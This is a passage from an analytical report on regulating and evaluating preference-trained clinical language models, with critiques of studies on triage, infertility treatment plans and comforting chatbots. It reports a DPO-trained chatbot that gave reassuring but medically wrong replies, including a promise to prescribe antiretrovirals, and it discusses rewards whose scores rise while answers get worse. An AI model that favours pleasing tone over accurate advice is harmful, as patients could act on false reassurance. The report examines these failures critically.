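US law has a more developed mechanism for planned updates. Since December 2022, device makers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application to market a device. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission. Other changes fall under the ordinary rules and often require a new submission. The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts.

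| Part of the plan | What it might contain for the triage assistant |
|---|---|
| Description of planned modifications | Retraining each quarter on up to 2,000 new comparisons, with the same language model, labelling instructions and intended use |
| Modification protocol | Who may judge answers, how many pairs get a second opinion, training settings, test cases, pass marks, and steps for release and withdrawal |
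| Impact assessment | Expected benefits, risks such as missed emergencies or new biases, and the combined effect of several updates |

The protocol must cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update procedure in enough detail for the FDA to judge in advance whether the updated device will remain safe and effective.

The procedure of continual preference training fits easily into such a plan, since these plans are meant for retraining on new data of the same kind. But nobody knows in advance what the nurses will prefer. A new head nurse may favor shorter answers, and a model trained on those preferences may begin to leave out the advice to return if symptoms get worse. The plan can only limit the consequences, by setting tests that every version must pass whatever the nurses have chosen.

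Those tests need to be independent of the training signal. Gao and colleagues showed, using artificial judges, that a reward model's score can keep rising while the answers get worse, so a higher preference score cannot be the standard for passing. Senior clinicians could agree on the correct urgency level for a set of past cases that the company never uses in training. Suppose the plan allows the assistant to miss at most 2% of emergencies. If it misses none in a test of 50 emergencies, the true miss rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to miss none in about 150 to support the 2% limit. The company would also need to replace some cases each quarter, because repeatedly choosing models by their scores on the same test gradually makes the test part of the training.

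Drift can also accumulate across quarterly updates, because DPO usually starts from the previous version, which resets the drift penalty to zero each quarter. If each update made a certain error 1.5 times as probable, four updates would make it about five times as probable, yet each version could still pass a test that compared it only with the previous one. The plan should therefore compare every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed. The FDA's guidance supports this, since the impact assessment has to compare the modified device with the unmodified one and consider the modifications' collective effect.

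With these limits, quarterly training looks compatible with a change control plan. A model that updated itself after every nurse's click would be much harder to include. The guidance allows for automatic updates, but the protocol would have to require testing of each one before it reached a patient, and clinicians would have no time to check an update after every click. New labelling instructions, a new language model or a version for children would probably each need a new submission.

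The same document could also be used in Europe, because Annex IV requires a detailed description of pre-determined changes, along with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

### Monitoring after release

The EU technical file must include a plan for monitoring performance after release and a description of relevant changes over the system's life. The Omnibus dropped a planned compulsory template for the monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

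Patient outcomes are better evidence of how well the assistant works than how often nurses overrule it, which is the most obvious measure. The company could count the patients whom the assistant marked as able to wait and who then deteriorated. The overrule rate can fall because the assistant has improved or because the nurses have stopped checking. If they have stopped checking, that would also contaminate the next quarter's comparisons.

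Such events are rare, so one hospital may have too few to detect a modest change in risk. If 3,000 patients a quarter get the "can wait" label and one in 200 deteriorates, the expected count is 15, and anything from 8 to 23 would be ordinary variation. An update that raised the risk by a third would raise the expected count only to 20, so it would usually go unnoticed. The company would have to combine results from several hospitals, and the confidentiality rules on sharing records would apply again. A good monitoring record would list these counts by model version and patient group, along with any serious incident and the decision to keep, correct or withdraw the version.

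### The same method in a bank

A bank could train an assistant for its complaints department in the same way, by having experienced staff compare draft replies. For fifteen years the main US reference for such a project was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on model risk. It called for validation by people with some independence from the model's developers and users. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

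The new text is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to question a model, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed. It does not require a separate validation department, and the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank is organized. Applied to preference data, effective challenge would mean that the team that wrote the labelling instructions does not make the final decision on the labels. An outside reviewer would judge a sample of pairs without seeing the original choices and would have the power to stop a release.

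However, the guidance does not cover the complaints assistant, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that such tools are still subject to the risk-management expectations that apply to banks in general. In its announcement, the OCC, which supervises national banks, said that the three agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative models. The reward model is a borderline case. Its scores resemble the quantitative estimates that the guidance covers, but it is used only to train a generative model.

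Even for models within its scope, the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods as proprietary, but considers it sound practice for a bank to understand the data used to develop a model it buys. For a preference-trained model, that includes knowing who made the comparisons and what instructions they were given.

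### Whether good records prove good feedback

One objection to all this is that documentation proves that a company followed a procedure, not that the feedback is good. If every nurse in the example had learned the same outdated rule about chest pain, the assistant would learn it too, even if the company's signed reports were complete. The objection is particularly strong on the Annex III route, where the provider assesses its own file.

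The regulators' texts answer the objection, though not in those words, by requiring evidence about results as well as process. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom the system will be used, and an explanation of why the chosen performance measures are appropriate. A company that reported only how often nurses preferred the new version would have trouble explaining why preference is an appropriate measure of safe triage. FDA change control plans depend on performance tests that the agency has reviewed in advance. The Federal Reserve's guidance comes closest to addressing the objection directly. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes when the model's design relies substantially on expert judgment, to evaluate that judgment.

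This works reasonably well in triage, because heart attacks among patients who were told to wait eventually reveal an outdated rule about chest pain. It also works for questions with official answers, such as questions about EU financial rules that the European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority have answered publicly. It works much less well for the tone of a reply to a complaint or the thoroughness of a legal memo, where no later event shows who was right. Expert opinion then has to serve as both the training signal and the test, so developers should at least use different experts for each.

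## Preference training on four clinical text tasks

A hospital that adds direct preference optimization (DPO) after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs more computing time and a rejected answer to every question. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured what DPO adds in four kinds of clinical text work. They concluded that SFT is enough for simple classification and that DPO improves results on harder tasks.

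The team fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. For each task, they trained a model with SFT, kept the version that did best on a development set, and trained it further with DPO. The DPO stage reused the questions and good answers from SFT and added only the rejected answers. They then compared the original model with the SFT and DPO versions on a separate test set.

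### Where the pairs came from

| Task | Training / test examples | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Standard in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: urinary tract infection, or only white blood cells in the urine | 300 / 200 | A physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis | The physician's diagnosis |
| Clinical reasoning: open-ended questions adapted from medical licensing exams | 4,095 / 410 | The official answer | A random wrong option from the exam | Grades from at least two physicians |
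| Summaries of hospital discharge notes in two or three sentences | 4,500 / 300 | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2 7B's summary | GPT-4's grade from 1 to 5 |
| Triage of patient messages: urgent or not, and physician or medical assistant | 1,300 / 200 | One physician's label | The other label | The same physician's label |

The article's table lists 700 classification cases, but its training, evaluation, development and test sets add up to 800. The correct total is probably 800, because the team asked GPT-4 to write 400 cases of each kind. Three physicians then corrected and varied the cases.

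In the classification and triage tasks, a physician chose a label, and the remaining label became the rejected answer. For the exam questions and summaries, which supplied more than four-fifths of the training examples, the study's physicians made no judgments before training. No physician compared two drafts to make any of the preference pairs.

The triage messages are the only real patient data in the study. They came from Stanford's outpatient clinics, and one physician on the team labelled 2,400 of them using written criteria. The team then removed messages that were ambiguous or needed no reply, which left 1,800. A working inbox contains such messages, so the models would probably do worse there. Because only one physician labelled the messages, the study couldn't measure agreement between raters, and the test measures how well a model matches that physician's labels. According to the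 article's author contributions, the lead author also analyzed the data.

Savage and colleagues published the data and models for the other three tasks. They kept the patient messages on a secured cloud account and did not release the models trained on them, so outsiders cannot check the result that comes closest to clinical practice.

### Results for both models

Three of the comparisons use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's positive verdicts that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of true positives that it finds):

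$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Task and measure | Model | Original | After SFT | After DPO | P value, DPO against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning, accuracy | Llama 3 | 7% | 28% | 36% | .003 |
| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% | .004 |
| Summaries, grade from 1 to 5 | Llama 3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | <.001 |
| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 | <.001 |
| Triage, physician or assistant, F1 | Llama 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | <.001 |
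| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 | <.001 |
| Triage, urgent or not, F1 | Llama 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | <.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | >.99 |
| Classification, F1 | Llama 3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | .55 |
| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | >.99 |

For the tasks with right and wrong answers, the team used McNemar's test, which compares two versions using only the items that one got right and the other got wrong. For the summaries, they used a paired t test. Because they made five comparisons, they required a P value below .01 instead of the usual .05.

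Mistral's SFT score for choosing between physician and assistant is 0.52 in the article's abstract and 0.58 in its body. The table uses 0.52 because Savage and colleagues report a gain of 0.14 from DPO in the abstract of their accepted manuscript, and subtracting that from the DPO score of 0.66 gives 0.52.

The exam result is the best supported. The two grading physicians agreed on 97.2% of answers, and a third settled the rest. Overall, the six model versions answered about 28% of the questions correctly. If both graders marked that share as correct, chance agreement would be 60% and kappa about 0.93. DPO gave each model about 30 more correct answers out of 410, but the better model still got 60% of the questions wrong.

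DPO took two to four times as much graphics-processor time as SFT. The abstract gives "2 to 3 times", but one of the article's examples exceeds that range: 1,000 training steps on summaries took about 50 minutes with SFT and 160 with DPO. DPO is also done in addition to SFT, so a hospital pays for both. On a single graphics processor, the combined expense is still small compared with that of physicians' time.

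Access to suitable models may be a bigger obstacle. Savage and colleagues wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer DPO for their commercial models. This was out of date for OpenAI, whose guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (June 2025) covers the method. But OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning platform, according to its DPO documentation. New customers have no access, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuning open models, such as the two in the study, does not depend on a vendor continuing to offer the service.

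### Missed urgent messages

Llama 3's F1 score for urgency rose from 0.79 to 0.91, which looks like one of the study's clearest successes. But the score depends on whether urgent or non-urgent messages count as positive, and the article does not specify which. The study's preprint, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), reported how many urgent and non-urgent messages each version labelled correctly.

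| Version | Urgent messages caught | Non-urgent messages labelled correctly | Urgent messages missed, per 100 messages | False alarms, per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 89% | 70% | 2 | 25 |
| Llama 3, SFT | 76% | 69% | 4 | 26 |
| Llama 3, DPO | 63% | 90% | 6 | 8 |
| Mistral, original | 63% | 85% | 6 | 12 |
| Mistral, SFT | 64% | 83% | 6 | 14 |
| Mistral, DPO | 76% | 78% | 4 | 18 |

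The last two columns assume that 17% of messages were urgent. Neither version of the paper gives the share, but at 17% the F1 for the non-urgent class matches all six published scores to two decimals. The scores cannot be for the urgent class, because a model that catches 63% of urgent messages has an F1 of at most 0.77, even with no false alarms.

Llama 3's higher score therefore came from fewer false alarms, while the share of urgent messages it missed rose from 11% in the original model to 37% after DPO. A program that labelled every message non-urgent would also score about 0.91. The score is misleading for Mistral too, because it fell slightly after DPO even though the model caught more of the urgent messages. A clinic would usually accept several false alarms to avoid missing one urgent message, so a release test that limited missed urgent messages could have rejected the version of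 Llama 3 with the highest F1 score.

The gain in choosing between physician and assistant is more convincing, because both models improved far more on messages that needed a physician than they lost on messages for an assistant. The original Llama 3 recognized only 30% of the messages that needed a physician, and SFT raised this to 34%. After DPO it recognized 80%, but its accuracy on messages for an assistant fell from 99% to 84%. Mistral went from 20% to 25% after SFT and 64% after DPO, while its accuracy on messages for an assistant fell from 94% to 89%.

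### Whether the rejected answers explain the gains

Savage and colleagues hypothesize that SFT strengthens "word-association" reasoning, which is enough for a task with a clear rule, and that DPO can teach the model more complex patterns because it sees bad answers next to good ones. None of their experiments isolates the effect of the rejected answers.

The classification result does little to show that contrasting right and wrong answers teaches models complex patterns. After SFT both models scored at least 0.97 on 200 test cases, so DPO had almost no room to improve them. A harder task with an equally clear rule would be a fairer test, and the preprint includes one that the journal article omits. The models had to find the cause of a low blood sodium level from three laboratory values, in cases that were otherwise worded identically. Neither method helped significantly. Llama 3's F1 was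 0.18 both before fine-tuning and after SFT, and 0.27 after DPO (P = .79), while Mistral's stayed at 0.16 after DPO. If contrast taught complex patterns in general, it should have helped here, although language models' weakness with numbers may have hidden the benefit.

In triage, the rejected answers added no information, because once a physician has labelled a message urgent, "non-urgent" must be the wrong label. With only two labels, making one more probable also makes the other less probable, so SFT already pushes the wrong label down. The large gain in recognizing messages for a physician must have another source, such as the different shape of the DPO loss, the additional training, or more careful tuning. The team tried three values of the drift coefficient β, which SFT does not have, so DPO may have had more chances to find a good configuration.

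The exam pairs are more informative, because exam writers make the wrong options plausible. But the team picked one of these options at random, without checking whether the model was likely to make that mistake. A physician could have reviewed the model's own wrong answers and selected errors it makes, or the most dangerous ones.

Additional training on good answers might have produced similar gains. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested this on general chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, then varied the chosen and rejected answers separately. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, better chosen answers raised the score on a standard chat test from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answer was always the best, changing the rejected answer kept the score between 33.6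 and 36.5. Continuing SFT on the best answers alone raised the model's score from 12.7 to 35.8, compared with 37.6 for a form of DPO in which the model generated the rejected answers during training.

This comparison leaves the medical question unresolved because Pan and colleagues trained their model on new answers, whereas the clinical models had already trained on theirs until the validation error stopped falling. More SFT on the same answers might not have improved the clinical models. A team could test this by starting from one SFT model and comparing further SFT, DPO with random wrong answers, and DPO with wrong answers that physicians had picked from the model's own output.

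The summaries raise a separate problem, because GPT-4 both wrote the chosen summaries and graded the results. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an AI judge favors models trained on its own text. The study trained separate versions of Mistral 7B on answers from GPT-4o and from Gemini 1.5, then used both of those models as judges. On average, a judge's win rate for the version trained on its own text was 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' rates for that version. The judges could not reliably recognize answers from the version trained on their text, so the bias probably works through style and format. When the judges supplied only verdicts on pairs of answers for DPO, the figure fell to 5.2%. The clinical summaries are closer to the first arrangement, because GPT-4's own text was the target answer in both stages.

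DPO improved the summaries by 0.13 and 0.10 points on a five-point scale. The low P values show that the improvement was consistent across notes, but a consistent bias toward GPT-4's style would also produce low P values. No physician checked whether the summaries had become more accurate or more useful.

The study therefore supports a narrower claim than Savage and colleagues make. A second round of training, using DPO on a few thousand examples or fewer, made two small models better at exam questions and at deciding who should answer a message. It is still unclear why, and the study did not test which drafts physicians prefer. They expected larger models to show the same trend but did not train any.

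### Wider margins, few additional correct answers

Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues also made preference pairs from exam questions in *MedLLM* (July 2026), but with a different result. Their medical model has 0.1 billion parameters, about a seventieth of Mistral's size. After SFT, they trained it with DPO on pairs that set the correct option against each wrong one.

They found that the margin between the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers grew 5.2-fold, from 0.10 to 0.54. A typical correct answer therefore went from about 1.1 to 1.7 times as likely as a wrong one. Yet average accuracy on four medical tests rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%. On the exam collection that Savage and colleagues adapted, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 28.1%; guessing among four options would give 25%.

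The two results are compatible because accuracy measures only whether the correct option comes first. The margin can grow a lot on questions the model already answered correctly without changing its choice on any other question. A growing margin during DPO training is therefore not evidence of a better medical model. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and did not supply missing knowledge. This could also explain the larger gains of Llama 3 and Mistral, which had more medical knowledge to draw on, but the studies differ in too many ways to confirm it. For example, Rahman and colleagues scored the probabilities of fixed options, while the clinical study asked for free-text answers.

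### Doctors' replies as the rejected answers

Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, wanted a chatbot that both informs and reassures patients. In the real online consultations they used, doctors often reply briefly. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 50,000 of these exchanges so that the patient sounded afraid, anxious, embarrassed, frustrated or distrustful and the doctor's reply was soothing. For DPO, they used the softened reply as the chosen answer and the doctor's original reply as the rejected one, though the original was not necessarily wrong.

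The researchers, not patients or physicians, decided in advance that every softened version was better. They then used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer those versions to the doctors' originals. A second language model rated the emotional warmth of the replies. DPO scored highest, averaging 0.67, against 0.64 for SFT and 0.54 for the original model. But on a measure of word overlap with the doctors' replies, DPO scored 23.8 and SFT 27.3. Word overlap is a crude test of medical content, since a reply can use a doctor's vocabulary and still give bad advice.

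The sample replies show the risk more clearly. One patient feared HIV after a condom broke and mentioned several negative tests over the past three months. The DPO model's reply contained warm reassurance, followed by a promise to prescribe antiretroviral medication. Another patient asked about burning pain in the feet. The SFT model's reply suggested a possible nerve problem and a visit to a neurologist, while the DPO model's reply promised support but didn't explain the pain. Tsai and Chen acknowledge that the emphasis on comfort can displace medical information. Their preference pairs rewarded a change of tone, and nothing in the training penalized kind-sounding replies that were medically wrong.

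## Infertility treatment plans: higher test scores, lower physician ratings

Unlike an exam question with one official answer, a patient's case often has several defensible treatment plans, so a model that better matches one doctor's plans may not be rated higher by specialists. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*. At West China Second University Hospital in Chengdu, they trained a model on infertility records with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained it further with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO raised the average score on automatic tests, but two specialists more often preferred the SFT model's plans. Both results are weaker than the term "alignment paradox" suggests.

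### Five decisions from one record

The study used 8,201 de-identified records from 2020 to 2022. The model received nine items about each patient, including age, weight, hormone levels, an ultrasound report and a medical history. It had to make five decisions and explain them.

| Decision | Possible answers | Weight in the GRPO reward |
|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | Primary, secondary or other | 0.2 |
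| Initial diagnosis | Free text | None |
| Treatment technique | 11 kinds of assisted reproduction | 0.3 |
| Ovarian stimulation regimen | 12 drug protocols | 0.3 |
| Starting dose of gonadotropin, a hormone that stimulates the ovaries | A number of international units (IU) | 0.2 |

The techniques belong to three families. In IVF (71% of the records), the laboratory mixes eggs and sperm in a dish. In ICSI (18%), an embryologist injects a single sperm into each egg. In preimplantation genetic testing (PGT, 11%), the laboratory tests embryos before transfer.

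### Explanations written after the decision

The charts recorded the doctors' decisions but not their full reasoning, and paying physicians to write thousands of explanations was too expensive. The team instead had GPT-4o write them from the record and the charted decision, with a prompt that included six example cases whose explanations two expert physicians had curated. The team then used SFT to train OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical model, to reproduce both the explanations and the decisions. The model therefore learned from plausible justifications of known decisions, and these justifications may differ from the doctors' actual reasons.

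The team had tested this method in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026). Two physicians rated explanations for 200 cases. The average rating for clinical accuracy was 4.18 out of 5 with six curated examples in the prompt and 3.85 without examples. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote those explanations, so the result doesn't directly validate explanations written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also graded the explanations in that study and gave almost all of them a 4, missing differences that the physicians saw.

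In the infertility study, GPT-4o also translated the free-text notes from Chinese and judged whether the models' diagnoses matched the charts. A specialist checked 50 of the translations and found one terminology error, which had no clinical consequences.

### Three layers of cases for further training

For direct preference optimization (DPO) and GRPO, the team built a "pyramid" of 1,678 examples from the training records. The bottom layer had 1,000 general cases. The SFT model had made at least one mistake in 700 of them and had chosen the right technique and regimen in the other 300. The middle layer had 628 cases from categories that the SFT model often confused, with error rates above 10%. The top layer had 50 curated, difficult cases, 25 that combined IVF with ICSI and 25 of short-protocol IVF. The team excluded the 821 test cases from the pyramid.

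In each DPO pair, the chosen answer was the charted decision with GPT-4o's explanation, and the rejected answer was the SFT model's output. No physician compared the two answers. In the 300 cases the SFT model handled well, the rejected answer recommended the same technique and regimen as the chosen one, so DPO could penalize it only for its wording, diagnosis or dose.

For GRPO, the model wrote five answers per patient and a formula scored them:

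$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{technique}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

Each part scores 1 if the answer matches the chart and 0 if it doesn't, except that the dose earns full credit within 25 IU of the charted dose and half credit within 50, because doctors usually adjust it in steps of 25. An answer with the right type and technique, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 IU off would score 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. The formula ignores the explanation, so the score would be the same even if the explanation were invented.

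The penalty for drifting from the SFT model was also weak. Its coefficient was 0.001, so an answer that had become ten times as probable would lose only about 0.002 points. The explanations could therefore change considerably, as long as the decisions matched the charts.

### A lead of 11 decisions

The fourth version in the comparison was the SFT model with guidelines in its prompt and an instruction to use them only when unsure.

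| Measure | SFT | SFT with guidelines | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type, accuracy | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Technique, accuracy | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Regimen, accuracy | 63.7% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Average of these three | 76.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Diagnosis, at least one part correct | 87.5% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| Diagnosis, all parts correct | 16.1% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
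| Dose, average error | 43.9 IU | 48.4 IU | 45.1 IU | 44.9 IU |

GRPO's average accuracy was 0.45 percentage points higher than SFT's, a net gain of 11 correct decisions out of 2,463. Across the 821 test cases, GRPO got 22 more techniques right, 11 fewer regimens and the same number of infertility types. The gain in technique had a P value of .02, or .12 after correction for multiple comparisons. SFT's dose error was slightly smaller, even though GRPO's reward included the dose. GRPO's largest improvement was in complete diagnoses, which GPT-4o graded and the reward did not include.

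The regimen scores are weak evidence of any model's skill. Liu and colleagues also calculated an F1 score for each of the 12 protocols and averaged them, which gives rare protocols as much weight as common ones. GRPO averaged 0.069, while a program that gave every patient the same protocol and was right as often as GRPO would average about 0.064. The models seem to have reached 60% accuracy mainly by recommending the clinic's usual treatment.

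DPO slightly improved the choice of technique but more than halved the share of diagnoses that were at least partly correct. The table shows its results after one pass through the pairs. After two passes, accuracy on technique fell from 75% to 12%. In a run of up to ten passes, the team used the loss on validation cases to decide when to stop, and accuracy still fell to 9%. The loss was a poor guide because it measures only the gap between the two answers in each pair.

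In the study's preprint, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) suggested that the long explanations in each pair shared so much text that the important differences had little influence on training. The 300 pairs whose rejected answers were largely correct may also have contributed. The result is evidence against making pairs this way, but only weak evidence about DPO with pairs that physicians have judged.

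### Fewer correct recommendations for ICSI

The GRPO model recommended the correct technique for 22 more patients than the SFT model did. It recommended standard IVF, the most common treatment, to about 443 of the 483 patients who had received it, up from 418 for the SFT model. But it was less accurate for the 96 patients who had received standard ICSI, recommending that technique to 52 of them, down from 61.

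The hand-picked top layer of the pyramid had mixed results. GRPO recognized 12 of the 76 short-protocol IVF cases, compared with 9 for SFT, but it recognized none of the 16 cases that combined IVF with ICSI, compared with one for SFT.

Doctors choose ICSI largely based on a semen analysis. Liu and colleagues note that this information appeared only in the free-text medical history, while the separate data fields mostly described the woman. That helps explain why ICSI is difficult for both models, but it can't by itself explain why GRPO did worse, since both models read the same records. The preprint proposed that ICSI cases gave GRPO a weaker signal because the reasons for ICSI overlap with those for other techniques.

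Another possible cause, also raised in the published article, is that rewarding correct final answers favors common choices. If a record leaves a 55% chance that the doctor chose IVF and a 45% chance of ICSI, the model gets the highest average reward by always recommending IVF in such cases. The reward did not count a missed ICSI case as worse than a missed IVF case. A hospital could change that by giving more weight to the errors it considers most harmful.

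The loss amounts to nine patients at one hospital, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap, so it could be due to chance. But a release decision based only on average accuracy would not have prompted anyone to check.

### What the two specialists preferred

Two specialists in reproductive medicine, who both coauthored the article, independently reviewed 100 cases. For each case they saw the SFT model's answer, the GRPO model's answer and the plan from the patient's chart, in random order and without labels. They chose the best of the three and rated the two models' answers. They did not review the DPO answers.

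| Result | SFT | GRPO | Charted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 51.2% | 26.2% | 22.6% |
| Reasoning, 1 to 5 | 4.17 | 4.08 | Not rated |
| Feasibility of treatment, 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.09 | Not rated |
| Diagnostic accuracy, 1 to 5 | 4.04 | 3.99 | Not rated |
| Answers with unsupported content | 18.5% | 15.0% | Not rated |

The rating differences are small. The preprint reported the gaps in reasoning and feasibility as statistically significant, with adjusted P values of .048 and .045. The published article used a stricter correction and tests better suited to five-point ratings, and the values rose to .07 and .06. Its abstract describes the SFT ratings only as "directionally higher".

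The specialists also agreed only about as often as chance would predict. They gave the same rating 41% of the time and came within one point of each other 93.7% of the time. Nearly all ratings were 3, 4 or 5, so if both had assigned ratings at random in the proportions they used overall, they would have matched about 46% of the time and come within one point about 93% of the time.

Weighted kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.05. Liu and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading when ratings cluster at the top of the scale, and also report two alternative coefficients of 0.26 and 0.32. But these are based on chance agreement of only 20% and 13%, which is too low for raters who used three of the five grades. The two sets of ratings have almost nothing in common except that both tend to be high.

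The specialists' choices of the best answer give a clearer result. When the team compared only SFT and GRPO, SFT won 66.2% of the time (P < .001). However, one specialist preferred SFT in 77.5% of these comparisons and the other in 54%, which is compatible with no preference in a sample of 100 cases. Much of the result therefore reflects one person's judgment. A third or fourth reviewer from another hospital would have shown whether that judgment was typical.

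By contrast, the specialists flagged unsupported content less often in GRPO answers (30 times in 200 reviews) than in SFT answers (37 times in 200 reviews), though the difference could easily be chance. Of the 67 flags, 55 were for harmless inventions such as a "breast cyst", 2 were for false details that might have led to unnecessary tests, and 10 were for content that could cause real harm if a doctor acted on it. The published breakdown combines the two models, so it doesn't show which was more dangerous. Liu and colleagues consider both models' rates of unsupported content far too high for clinical use.

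### How strong the paradox is

Liu and colleagues define the paradox as training that makes a model more accurate on structured measures but lowers physicians' opinion of its reasoning and treatment plans. They argue that three independent measurements support it: the ratings, the choice of the best answer and the drop in ICSI performance. The first two are not independent, because they come from the same two people judging the same 100 cases. The third is a loss of accuracy, so it doesn't show that physicians trust the model less as it becomes more accurate.

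The feasibility ratings hardly depended on whether the model matched the chart. SFT plans with the correct dose averaged 4.23, and those with an incorrect dose averaged 4.19. GRPO plans averaged 4.07 and 4.10, respectively. Matching the charted technique or regimen changed the average by at most 0.07 points. Either the specialists saw several acceptable plans for most patients, or they paid more attention to the quality of the explanation than to the decisions. In both cases, there is little reason to expect a model that matches the charts more often to get higher ratings.

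Style may explain part of the preference for SFT, which trained the model to imitate explanations based on physician-curated examples. GRPO started from that model, but its reward did nothing to preserve the style of those explanations. However, the charted plans were chosen least often, even though their explanations came from the same GPT-4o prompt and two specialists had then checked and edited them. If style were decisive, the charted plans should have done at least as well as SFT's.

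The specialists may instead have disliked some of the treating doctors' recorded decisions. The records omitted patients' preferences and finances, so a sensible decision could look odd to a reviewer. The team could distinguish between these possibilities by having specialists judge the plans without the models' reasoning, or with the two models' reasoning swapped.

The proposed mechanism is plausible, though this study doesn't establish it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that checking only the final action can reward a correct answer reached by an unreliable procedure. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) provide experimental support in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*. Their system classified how strongly published evidence links a gene to a disease. GRPO with a reward only for the final classification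 raised accuracy from 0.195 to 0.732, but the system's choice of evidence to examine matched the experts' records poorly, with an F1 of 0.392. Adding a reward for examining the right evidence raised the F1 to 0.520 and accuracy to 0.750, so improving the process did not require giving up accuracy. However, no clinician rated the explanations.

Reinforcement learning can also improve both answers and clinicians' ratings. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), three clinicians compared explanations from a small model before and after training on 521 psychiatry questions, without knowing which version wrote each one. The trained model answered more questions correctly and received higher ratings for its explanations. On questions the model got wrong before training and right afterward, the rating for clinical accuracy and completeness rose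 by an average of 2.18 points. The clinicians had good reason to rate correct responses higher because the psychiatry questions had definite correct answers, whereas the charted infertility plans provide no such fixed standard.

### Choosing a reward for treatment plans

A verifiable reward is only as good as its reference answer. The chart is probably a good standard for infertility type, which follows largely from the patient's history. But the choice of stimulation regimen also depends on the doctor's preferences and the hospital's habits, so an all-or-nothing reward can penalize a reasonable alternative.

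Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*. They used the records of 950 patients and treated each documented plan as one defensible choice among several. An AI judge awarded up to five points each for gathering the necessary information, choosing a treatment and connecting the evidence to the recommendation. A treatment clinically equivalent to the documented one could earn substantial credit.

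Their best version scored about 80% higher than the untrained model and about 19% higher than GPT-5.2. However, those scores come from the same reward used in training, and the comparison with an oncologist covered only a few cases. Rewarding the reasoning also means relying on opinion again, in this case the AI judge's. In the earlier infertility study, GPT-4o missed differences in reasoning that physicians saw, so a team would have to check its judge against specialists before training on the judge's scores.

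The infertility study does not show that expert judgment would make a better training signal, because its specialists judged only the finished models and none was trained on their preferences. A reward model trained on their ratings would have learned mostly noise. Their choices of the best answer would have been more usable, but the model might have learned one specialist's preferences. A hospital that wants to train on expert judgment should first measure agreement on a small sample and revise the instructions if agreement is as low as it was here.

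A reasonable design for such a hospital would use fixed rules where the chart is a reliable standard and a specialist-approved list of acceptable regimens where it isn't. Specialists from several hospitals could then judge the explanations and the whole plan, with separate results for groups such as ICSI patients. No one has tested this combination on infertility plans.

Neither the charts nor the specialists' opinions show which plan would have been best for the patient. The study did not measure egg yield, complications or births. Adding outcomes from the hospital's files would show only what happened under the treatment each patient received, so the result of any different plan a model recommended would still be unknown.

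The team's earlier article therefore calls for prospective studies that measure safety and patient outcomes. *Study of comparative performance of general-purpose LLM-based systems in predicting IVF outcomes* recommends testing at several centers and including live birth among the measures. Clinical use is already beginning. In August 2026, a hospital in Sichuan began piloting an AI assistant that helps doctors assess stimulation protocols and starting medication, according to 钛媒体's *中国首个辅助生殖诊疗AI智能体上线*, a Chinese news report.

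## Physician feedback on ChatGPT's health and mental health answers

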